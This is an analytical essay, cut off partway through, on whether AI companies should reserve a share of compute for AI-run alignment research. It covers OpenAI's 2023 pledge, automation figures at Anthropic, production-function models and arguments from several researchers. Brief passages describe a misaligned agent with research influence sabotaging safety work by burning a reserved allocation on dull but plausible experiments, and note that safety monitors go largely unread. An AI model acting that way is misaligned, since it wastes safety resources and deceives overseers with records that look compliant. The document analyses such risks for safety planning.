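# Reserving compute for automated alignment research

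## What it would mean to reserve compute for AI-run alignment research

Reserving compute for automated alignment research means that, once AI systems can carry out research, an AI company would set aside a large part of its computing power for AI systems working on how to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Supporters of this proposal expect a period of months in which AI does research far faster than people can, and they want safety work to have enough chips during that time.

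Compute is the chips and running time that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended aims. It is part of safety research, which also includes monitoring AI systems while they work and evaluating their risks. Capability research makes AI systems more able. The reserved share is the fraction of a developer's compute that it sets aside for alignment research done by AI.

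### Three uses of compute

A frontier developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers takes compute for every answer a model generates. Capability research includes the long training runs that produce each new model, and many smaller runs that test ideas before researchers try them on a large one. Safety research also needs compute, for instance to train a small model with a known flaw and see whether a proposed test detects it. Most of this work can run on the same chips, so giving more chip time to one use leaves less for the others. Safety research has the weakest commercial case for that time, because customers pay for the chips and capability research keeps those customers from leaving for a rival.

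Outsiders rarely see how a developer divides its compute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it released its own split for one week of July 2026. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company cautioned against judging safety effort by its share of compute, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

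That caution applies more to research by people than to research by AI. A human researcher uses only experiment compute, the compute for training runs and tests. An AI researcher also uses inference compute, the compute for running a finished model, because it is itself a model. Research is labor-bound when the number and skill of the researchers limit it, so that more compute adds little. It is compute-bound when more compute increases output even with no more human researchers. Reserving a large share of compute makes sense only to the extent that automation shifts alignment research from labor-bound to compute-bound.

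### What an automated alignment researcher does all day

An AI agent is a model that can run programs, read the results and continue for many steps without new instructions. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. It works much like a human researcher but can also work through the night. The agent reads the question and earlier results, forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it and starts a training run. During the run, it can read what other agents have found. When the run's results arrive, it has to judge whether they are meaningful, write them up for the other agents to use and choose the next experiment.

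In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a project it published in April 2026, in which agents built on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day be in the weaker model's position. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents designed every experiment, worked in parallel and shared their findings as they went. Together they worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. At that price a developer could afford a great many such agents, and the number it ran would depend on how much compute it was willing to set aside.

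*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond. Each agent can use more compute when people have to step in less often.

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

The best-known version of this idea dates from July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work until it could align systems much more capable than people. OpenAI gave the effort four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by the time of the announcement, but dissolved the team in May 2024.

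The plan depended on aligning the automated researcher. The team meant to develop a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to grade alone, using AI systems to help with the grading. It would then search the resulting model for bad behavior and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

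Leike defended the plan by arguing that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI researchers that outpaced them. Skeptics replied that closely watching one human-level system is very different from running huge numbers of fast copies, and that nobody knew how to run the copies safely. The same disagreement applies to every later version of the proposal, because more compute helps research only if somebody can tell good research from bad.

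### What a promise has to specify

"A fifth of our compute" can mean very different amounts, depending on which compute the developer counts and when. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, doubles that every year, and always uses half for research and half to serve customers. After three years it has 800 units. A promise of 20% of all compute would then be 160 units, and 20% of research compute would be 80. A promise of 20% of the compute secured by the date of the announcement, which is how OpenAI worded its pledge, would still be 20 units, or 2.5% of the developer's current total. These numbers are invented, but the three promises would differ widely for any fast-growing developer.

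A reserve also needs a trigger. No company will leave expensive chips idle until AI is good enough at alignment research, so in practice a reserve is a promise to reassign chips that are being used for something else, and the developer has to specify when that will happen. A calendar date is easy to check, but it may come years before AI can do useful alignment research, or months after. A capability milestone fits the purpose better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. Even this milestone is imperfect, because an agent may write excellent code well before it can think of an alignment experiment worth running. A developer could also tie the trigger to the pace of AI progress.

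How long the share lasts matters most in what some writers call the crunch period, the months when AI research speeds up sharply and a company that gives up compute could lose its lead. Reserving a share for only those months takes far less compute in total than reserving it permanently, but the company must give up that compute when it will least want to.

A reservation also depends on who controls the chips. If the chief executive can reassign them when the company is under pressure, the reserved share is no better protected than the rest of the budget. A board committee or an outside body would be harder to overrule, but also further from the research. Fixing the percentage may not be enough either, because a developer could meet it with its oldest chips, or while keeping its strongest unreleased model for capability research.

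"Alignment research" may be the hardest term to define. Developers already have commercial reasons to monitor their agents and to make models follow instructions, and a company could count that work toward its reserved share without doing anything new. Some alignment research also makes models more capable, an effect called spillover. For example, a method that lets a weak supervisor train a strong model would be useful even to a company that cared only about selling the strong model. If the definition were loose, a developer could fill much of its reserved share with projects it wanted for their capability gains.

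### How far AI research is automated

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It rates its AI research and development on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much of each kind of work AI was doing, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Claude led about 26% of the work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large pieces under close human direction. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

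Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. They also report that OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday by November.

An obvious weakness of Anthropic's index is that Claude graded Claude. The index also measures who does the work, and a company can hand over a lot of work to AI without moving much faster. The main outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were gaining capability on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised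 by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The doubling is less certain than it sounds. The public evidence for it is an index of benchmark scores, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot determine which explanation is right.

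If the doubling is right, AI has made researchers much more than twice as fast, since their labor is only one input to progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the speedup at perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

These measurements matter for choosing a trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from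 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed an early warning threshold. With a trigger of this kind, a company could be due to reserve compute while it and its reviewers still disagreed about whether the trigger had been met.

AI has taken over some parts of research much faster than others. Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of all AI research and development to agents inside the companies Handoff, and they track it separately for carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents now carry out most of the work. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Agents are also taking over review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts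 of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has changed least. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff still approve releases and other steps that would be hard to reverse.

Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect to complete the transfer in 2027 or 2028, and that no developer can yet guarantee that its agents are aligned. They describe how a misaligned agent with influence over research could slow safety work by approving experiments that waste resources. A reserved share of compute would be an easy target, because the agent could use up the whole allocation on dull but plausible experiments and the company's records would still show that it had kept its promise.

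METR's evidence so far points to clear limits on what AI can do alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers there spoke of "signs of life". Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the results on tasks that called for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new evaluations of AI systems useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure on evaluations matters more here, because designing tests that reveal what a model will do is a large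 part of safety research.

Models do far better when they are given a fixed target. In a standard Anthropic exercise, Claude must make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. Anthropic also sees early signs of progress in judgment. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the human choice left room for improvement, so the scores show that newer models improve on older ones but are weak evidence of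 whether models can yet match a good researcher in ordinary work.

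## How automation makes compute the limit on safety research

Safety research needs researchers to think of experiments and chips to run them, and a team that is short of one gets little from more of the other. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research in general, and the same form can serve for safety research:

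R = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the research a team completes in a month, L is its research labor in full-time researchers, and E is its experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter compared with labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a team can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. The exponent ρ (rho) stands for an expression in σ, which keeps the formula short. Economists call the formula a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same at every mix of labor and compute.

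Researchers who are short of chips can plan more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or stop bad runs early. If that works well, σ is above 1. If an idea can only be tested by training a large model, σ is close to 0, because planning cannot replace the training run. When σ = 1, the formula simplifies to R = E^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

### A hundred people with more and more chips

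Suppose a safety team has 100 people, each of whom now uses one unit of compute for experiments. Suppose also that labor and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5) and are fairly poor substitutes for each other (σ = 0.5). The formula then reduces to R = 2EL/(E + L), so 100 people with 100 units of compute produce an output of 100.

Now the developer gives the team 1,000 units of compute. It can reassign chips much faster than it can hire good safety researchers, so L stays at 100. Output rises to 182, which is less than double for ten times the compute. A further 1,000 units brings it to 190. The team is labor-bound, and no amount of compute will bring its output to 200, because R in this formula is always less than twice L.

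*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a rougher way to see this, using a standard result about budgets. If an organization divides its spending well, the percentage gain in output from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of the spending. A safety team that spends 80% of its budget on salaries and 20% on compute would therefore get about 0.2% more research from 1% more compute.

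### When compute also buys the researchers

Once AI can do a researcher's job, labor has a second source:

L = H + K/c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the inference compute the developer spends on running AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to run one AI that gets as much done as one person. The reserved compute, S, now has to cover both uses, so S = E + K. Whitfill and Wu write labor in almost the same way, but add a term for improvements in algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies.

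Suppose first that c = 1, so running an AI researcher takes as much compute as one person's experiments. Output is highest when an extra unit of compute would add as much in experiments as in running AI researchers, which with these numbers happens when E equals L. Out of 1,000 units, 550 go to experiments and 450 go to running 450 AI researchers, who together with the 100 people make 550. Output is 550, three times what the people achieved alone with the same chips. Doubling the reserve to 2,000 units raises output to 1,050, whereas the same doubling added about 5% when only people could do the work. Compute now limits the research, and output grows almost in proportion to the reserve while the human team stays the same size.

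Splitting the compute badly would waste most of this. If the developer ran 900 AI researchers and left 100 units for experiments, output would be 182, the same as 100 people produced with 1,000 units. The developer would then be short of chips for experiments instead of researchers.

The compute needed to run each AI researcher also falls over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates of how fast AI has become cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance, to get a baseline of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an AI researcher would need a quarter of the compute after a year and a half, though the range of estimates runs from eight months to a little over three years. When c is a quarter, the best split of 1,000 units is 683 for experiments and 317 for running 1,267 AI researchers, and output is 911.

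| Reserved compute (units) | Output of 100 people alone | With AI researchers at 1 unit each | With AI researchers at ¼ unit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 550 | 911 |
| 2,000 | 190 | 1,050 | 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 5,050 | 8,911 |

In the first row, where the team has only its original 100 units of compute, automation brings no gain if each AI researcher needs the higher amount of compute to run, and an 11% gain if each needs the lower amount. This is because every AI researcher uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. So an AI company that automates its safety team without giving it more compute may see little change.

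When each AI researcher needs a quarter as much compute to run, the share of the reserve that goes to running them falls from 45% to 32%, even though there are nearly three times as many of them. Experiments then become the scarce input, and with σ below 1 the developer does best to put the freed compute into them. With σ above 1, it would put a growing share into running more researchers.

The table overstates the gains from automation because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising R to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1 before counting it as progress. If λ were 0.5, increasing R from 100 to 550 would bring only 2.3 times as much progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a company gains much less from having several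 times as many people than from having its people work several times faster. Extra chips mostly let a company run more copies of an AI researcher, so they add the less valuable kind of labor.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers. One percent of that compute would run at least 10,000 AI researchers, but their experiments would also need compute.

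### When experiments become the new limit

With a reserve of 1,000 units and c at 1, the output of people alone depends on the elasticity σ. It is 100 if σ is 0, 182 if σ is 0.5, 316 if σ is 1 and 433 if σ is 2. With AI researchers and the best split, output is 550 at all four values, because the developer can divide the reserve so that labor and experiments are equal. So the harder it is to replace experiments with labor, the less a reserve helps a human team and the more automation raises the reserve's value.

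After that, σ determines whether progress has a ceiling as AI researchers get better and cheaper while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is below 1, it does. In the example with σ = 0.5, a reserve of 1,000 units can never produce more than 2,000, even if the AI researchers cost nothing to run and all the chips go to experiments. If σ is 1 or more, better AI can keep increasing the output of the same reserve without limit.

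The right size for the reserve therefore depends heavily on σ. A developer that believes σ is high could set aside a modest amount of compute and wait for its AI to improve. If σ is low, better AI soon stops helping, and only a larger reserve allows more research.

Small differences in σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, greatly change how much adding AI researchers can speed up progress when compute is fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers ρ = −0.2, which corresponds to σ of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software about 30 times with the same experiment compute. At σ = 0.5, with labor and compute weighted equally, the limit is 2 times, although both values of σ describe labor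 and compute as poor substitutes.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected AI labor to substitute for some compute. They said that abundant AI labor could get considerably more insight out of limited compute by removing subtle bugs, stopping hopeless runs early, working at smaller scales and choosing projects better. They estimated an overall speedup of 2 to 20 times and stressed how unsure they were.

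### What the estimates are worth

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of AI companies. They gathered headcounts, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. The more companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the better the two inputs probably substitute for each other. The raw figures gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labor replace each other easily.

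A second version gave the opposite result. Companies that train larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

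It would be a mistake to average the two.

Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first version has better data behind it, but the estimate collapsed when training compute was added to the analysis, which should not have happened if that version described the companies correctly. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. That is hard to reconcile with a research-to-training ratio of one to three, unless the two sources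 define research and training very differently.

In later work, Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and trace the disagreement to whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in those models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could improve those methods. Redwood Research prefers a Cobb-Douglas form, with progress in AI algorithms equal to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Four times the labor with the same compute then gives about 2.15 times the progress. The exponents are a guess, and Redwood considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give between 1.5 and 2.6 times the progress.

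Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The value comes from an economic model built by Epoch AI and describes how well one research task can substitute for another, so it is not a newer measurement of the same quantity. Tadepalli's model does not include experiment compute.

Even a good estimate for AI companies might be wrong for safety research. Most of their staff and compute go to capability work, so the data are weak evidence about the few people who work on safety. The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of labor and chips, while a safety team usually gets whatever compute the company allots to it. The reason for expecting a low σ may not apply either. A new training algorithm has to work on the largest model to be useful, whereas a test for deception might teach researchers a lot on a small one. But some dangerous behavior may appear only in the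 most capable models, and experiments on it would have to grow with those models, as they do in capability research.

Developers could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, or varying only AI labor instead of human labor, which would be cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute developers spend on research, which is K in the formula above. A developer that asked its safety managers these three questions would know more about how large a reserve should be than anyone can work out from public figures.

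### How much compute different safety work needs

Theoretical research needs almost no experiments. An AI trying to prove that some training method rewards honesty needs only inference compute, just as a human doing the same work needs time to think. For theory, a is therefore close to zero in the formula, and nearly the whole reserve should go to running AI theorists.

Experiments on small models take very little compute, but checking a new alignment method on a frontier model could take a sizable fraction of the compute used in a real training run. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports that Anthropic leans toward running ten experiments on weak models over one compute-intensive experiment on a large model. This approach suits automated researchers because they can design and monitor many small runs at once, but it fails when the results don't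 carry over to larger models.

Unlike research, monitoring uses compute whenever a model is working, so the amount it needs grows with use. If a monitor takes 5% as much compute as the agent it watches, monitoring will add 5% to the compute the developer uses to run agents. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* separates safety work that needs a lot of compute in advance, to solve a scientific problem, from work that needs it at runtime, for instance to improve monitoring. Only the first is research, and if a developer used one reserve for both, monitoring could use up the compute its researchers needed.

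Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can take little compute or an enormous amount. A model can label another model's features, the patterns inside it that correspond to concepts, through many small inference jobs. Finding the features can take far more compute. Anthropic's researchers searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they had probably found only a tiny fraction of them. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods they had would take much more compute than training the model had.

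Those differences affect a common argument for automating safety work. Supporters say that safety research needs less compute than capability research, because few safety experiments come near the size of a frontier training run, so AI labor should speed it up more. Suppose that capability research follows Redwood Research's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, and that safety research has invented exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. Ten times the labor with the same experiment compute would make capability research 3.5 times as fast and safety research 6.3 times as fast.

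The argument is plausible for theory and small training experiments. But if safety research needs few experiments, a small reserve could already run more AI researchers than a company can usefully direct, which would weaken the case for reserving a large share of compute. The interpretability example supports a larger share, since fully accounting for a frontier model's features could use up almost any reserve. It is a weak basis for a budget, though, because the estimate concerns one ambitious goal and one generation of methods, and most interpretability research works with a partial account. A developer would have to decide which safety problems to work on before it could say how much compute they needed.

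### Automating a pipeline and automating research

Compute can become more useful to safety before AI can do all of a researcher's work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out at scale. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas.

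Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In a pipeline, thousands of agents do this around the clock with methods that people have devised, whereas in automated research the agents would invent new kinds of attack. Evaluations can also be built in a pipeline, where people describe a danger they are worried about and agents create and improve a very large collection of test scenarios for it. Much interpretability work also becomes routine once somebody has answered the conceptual question, and an AI can then label features or check earlier labels for mistakes.

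The Anthropic project on weak supervisors falls somewhere between the two, since people still chose the problem.

A pipeline lets a fixed number of people use far more chips, but only to run procedures they have already thought of. The returns eventually fall, because the millionth scenario of a familiar type rarely shows anything new. Research automation can add new procedures when the old ones yield little, so only research automation makes L grow with compute in the way the worked example assumed.

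The Apollo post asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into predictable improvements in safety. Capability researchers have had such a method for years, because larger training runs reliably produce better models. For safety, one candidate is to train a monitor against a second model that keeps learning to evade it. The post suggests that a well-designed version could use more than $1 million of compute and still show steady returns, but that amount may be as little as a thousandth of $1 billion. A developer that reserved a large share of its compute before it had more such methods, or AI that could invent them, would have trouble using it well.

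### When part of the work stays human

So far the example has assumed that AI can do every part of a researcher's job. Suppose instead that people still have to do a tenth of the work. A project that used to take ten weeks then includes one week of human work. If AI does the other nine weeks of work twenty times as fast, the project takes about a week and a half, a speedup of 6.9 times. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take a week. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the speedup can never exceed 1 divided by the share of the work that does not get faster. The limit is 10 times if that share is a tenth and 20 times if it is a twentieth.

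In the worked example, 100 people who spent all their time on the human tenth of the work could support the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, counting themselves. With c = 1, the team would reach that point, and an output of 1,000, at a reserve of 1,900 units. Beyond that reserve, labor limits the team again. Ten times as much compute, 19,000 units, would raise output only to about 1,900, while a fully automated team would reach 9,550. At that stage, cutting the human part from 10% to 5% would raise the limit as much as doubling the number of people.

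Amdahl's law is the strictest case because it assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. Tadepalli gives a more general ceiling of H × h^(−1/(1−σ)), where H is the research people could do alone, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ here measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, if people must do one tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what they could do alone. With the same human share, a team with the equivalent of twenty AI researchers for every person would work about 20 times as fast as the people alone, compared with 21 times if AI could do everything. Under Amdahl's law, the team would work only 10 times as fast.

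Some evidence from software work suggests that the strict version of the bottleneck argument is too pessimistic. Kwa (2026), a note on METR's website, uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps only with coding. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, total output could at most double, and researchers would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that the other work limits output less strictly, and Kwa estimates that each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. The figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code or if people now write code that hardly matters, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the modeling.

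Coding may also be a poor guide to the parts of safety research that people are likely to keep doing themselves, which Africa expects to be turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. More code can make up for some lack of planning, but running many careful experiments does little to make up for choosing the wrong question. σ for this work could therefore be close to zero, and the limit close to Amdahl's.

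## The case for promising a share of compute in advance

A company could have AI researchers good enough to work on alignment and still use nearly all of them to make AI more capable. Supporters of an early promise want the company to rule that out before it faces the choice. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will greatly speed up capability research.
2. Safety research has to keep pace at every stage, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.
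3. Once AI does the research, the pace of safety work depends on how much compute it gets.
4. Unless a company decides otherwise beforehand, it will give most of its compute to capability research.

If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, the speedup has already begun. The example of the 100-person safety team showed how the pace of safety work comes to depend on compute. The other two premises are easier to dispute.

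### Two feedback loops

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, people use AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same work better. In the safety loop, people get better at handling the next, more capable AI by using AI they can safely rely on.

Carlsmith's worst scenarios begin when the capability loop speeds up while safety work still depends on people, who are few and work slowly. Carlsmith calls this "a recipe for disaster", unless alignment needs only a little human work or companies hold capability research back for long enough. A developer that falls behind on safety may also be unable to catch up, because it would have to rely on AI it does not know how to make safe.

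Carlsmith wants developers to aim for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could then help with the remaining work. But a developer could build it and still fail by giving it too little time, compute or attention from the company's leaders. The only remedy Carlsmith offers is to "actually make the necessary investment of compute, staff-time, money, etc."

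Carlsmith does not name a percentage or ask for a promise, and thinks holding back capability research would remain extremely important even with automated alignment research. Supporters of an early promise also claim that companies will not make the investment when the time comes unless they have already committed to it.

### Which research speeds up first

If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, a small share of compute might be enough for safety research to keep up. But the researcher Jan Wehner expects most capability research to speed up first. Wehner forecast the order in which different areas of AI research would become ten times as fast, but not the dates.

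Wehner imagines two futures. In the first, capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research does not speed up much until 2032. Over those two years, capability researchers would make as much progress as they would have made in twenty years at the old pace, while alignment researchers would make perhaps little more than two years' worth. In the second, AI helps to solve the main safety problems first, while a shortage of compute holds back capability research.

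For the forecast, Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capability research on seven factors, including how easily researchers can tell success from failure and how much they depend on new ideas. Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on each factor, where 10 is the most favorable to automation. The scores combine Wehner's judgment, formed partly by skimming papers, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Wehner then took a weighted average of each area's scores.

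Four of the five capability areas scored higher than every safety area. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The fifth capability area, new algorithms for pre-training (the long first phase of training), scored poorly because testing them takes so much compute.

The most important reason for the gap is feedback. Capability researchers can often check whether a number went up, while safety researchers may not know whether they have made progress. Developers also find it easier to train AI on work with a clear measure of success. The capability areas average 7.5 on feedback and the safety areas 3.4. Wehner also expects safety research to depend more on new insights, to have less published work for AI to learn from and to attract less investment from companies. A misaligned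 AI would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capability research. But Wehner thinks a shortage of compute limits safety research less.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers not to rely on it heavily, because the results depend on weights that are little more than guesses. Feedback and the need for compute have equal weight, and their effects nearly cancel. Slightly more than doubling the weight on compute would make the averages for safety (5.21) and capability (6.45) equal. Wehner also left out how well many agents can divide up a field's work and where that work would have to wait for people. A better AI model might speed up every area at almost the same time.

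Wehner ranked evaluations of dangerous capabilities as the safety area most open to automation. In METR's tests, models kept improving on verifiable tasks but designed no useful evaluations. These results fit Wehner's reasoning better than the ranking itself.

Wehner would like companies to commit a percentage of their compute to safety research. If safety research lags as Wehner expects, it will need more AI labor than it would if AI sped it up as much as other AI research. But more labor can make up for a smaller speedup only if somebody can tell which of the extra research is good, and Wehner expects safety to lag mainly because feedback is poor.

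### Will companies treat AI researchers like human ones?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that companies will put much of their AI on alignment. They assign only a small fraction of their human researchers to it today. Dickens asks why it doesn't make sense to assign most of those researchers to alignment now, if it will make sense to assign most human-level AI to it later. He expects companies to divide their AI researchers much as they divide their human ones, and to give the same reason. The first company to build human-level AI will have a rival at most a few months behind, so it will again conclude that it has to keep advancing capabilities.

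The little public evidence on compute supports the same conclusion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in the one week for which the company has published a breakdown.

Companies could answer that today's models are far from being able to cause a catastrophe, so they can sensibly push ahead now and switch to safety once their AI comes close. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were already more careful, and thinks a company with such a plan should demonstrate it by moving resources to safety today.

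Another reply is that companies will keep the same split, but that this isn't fatal. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still does so when it has human-level AI. Its alignment workforce would become more capable as the problem became harder. Alignment research might even speed up more than capability research, if it needs less compute for experiments. But whether this is enough depends on how hard alignment is, and a larger share would still improve the odds of solving it.

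The comparison with human staff also has a weakness, because the current division of people partly reflects who is available. Few people have the skills for alignment research, and hiring them takes months, whereas a company can reassign an AI researcher in minutes. A company could therefore move its AI researchers to alignment when danger approached, but it could move them back just as quickly when a rival caught up.

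Dickens wants companies to shift toward safety now, and estimates a more than 50% chance of human extinction even if they carry out their plans for AI-run alignment research as they usually describe them. But Dickens's argument also gives anyone who hopes to make those plans work a good reason to ask for a commitment. A company that sincerely intends to shift toward safety later loses little by promising to do so, and one that refuses gives outsiders a reason to doubt its intentions. This holds only if breaking the promise would hurt the company.

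### Choosing a number before the facts are in

A company may object that nobody yet knows how productive AI-run safety research will be, so it is too early to choose a share. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested this objection with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator divides one developer's compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts. The risk of catastrophe in each month is

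risk = risk without new safety knowledge × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge built up so far. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk in every later month. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

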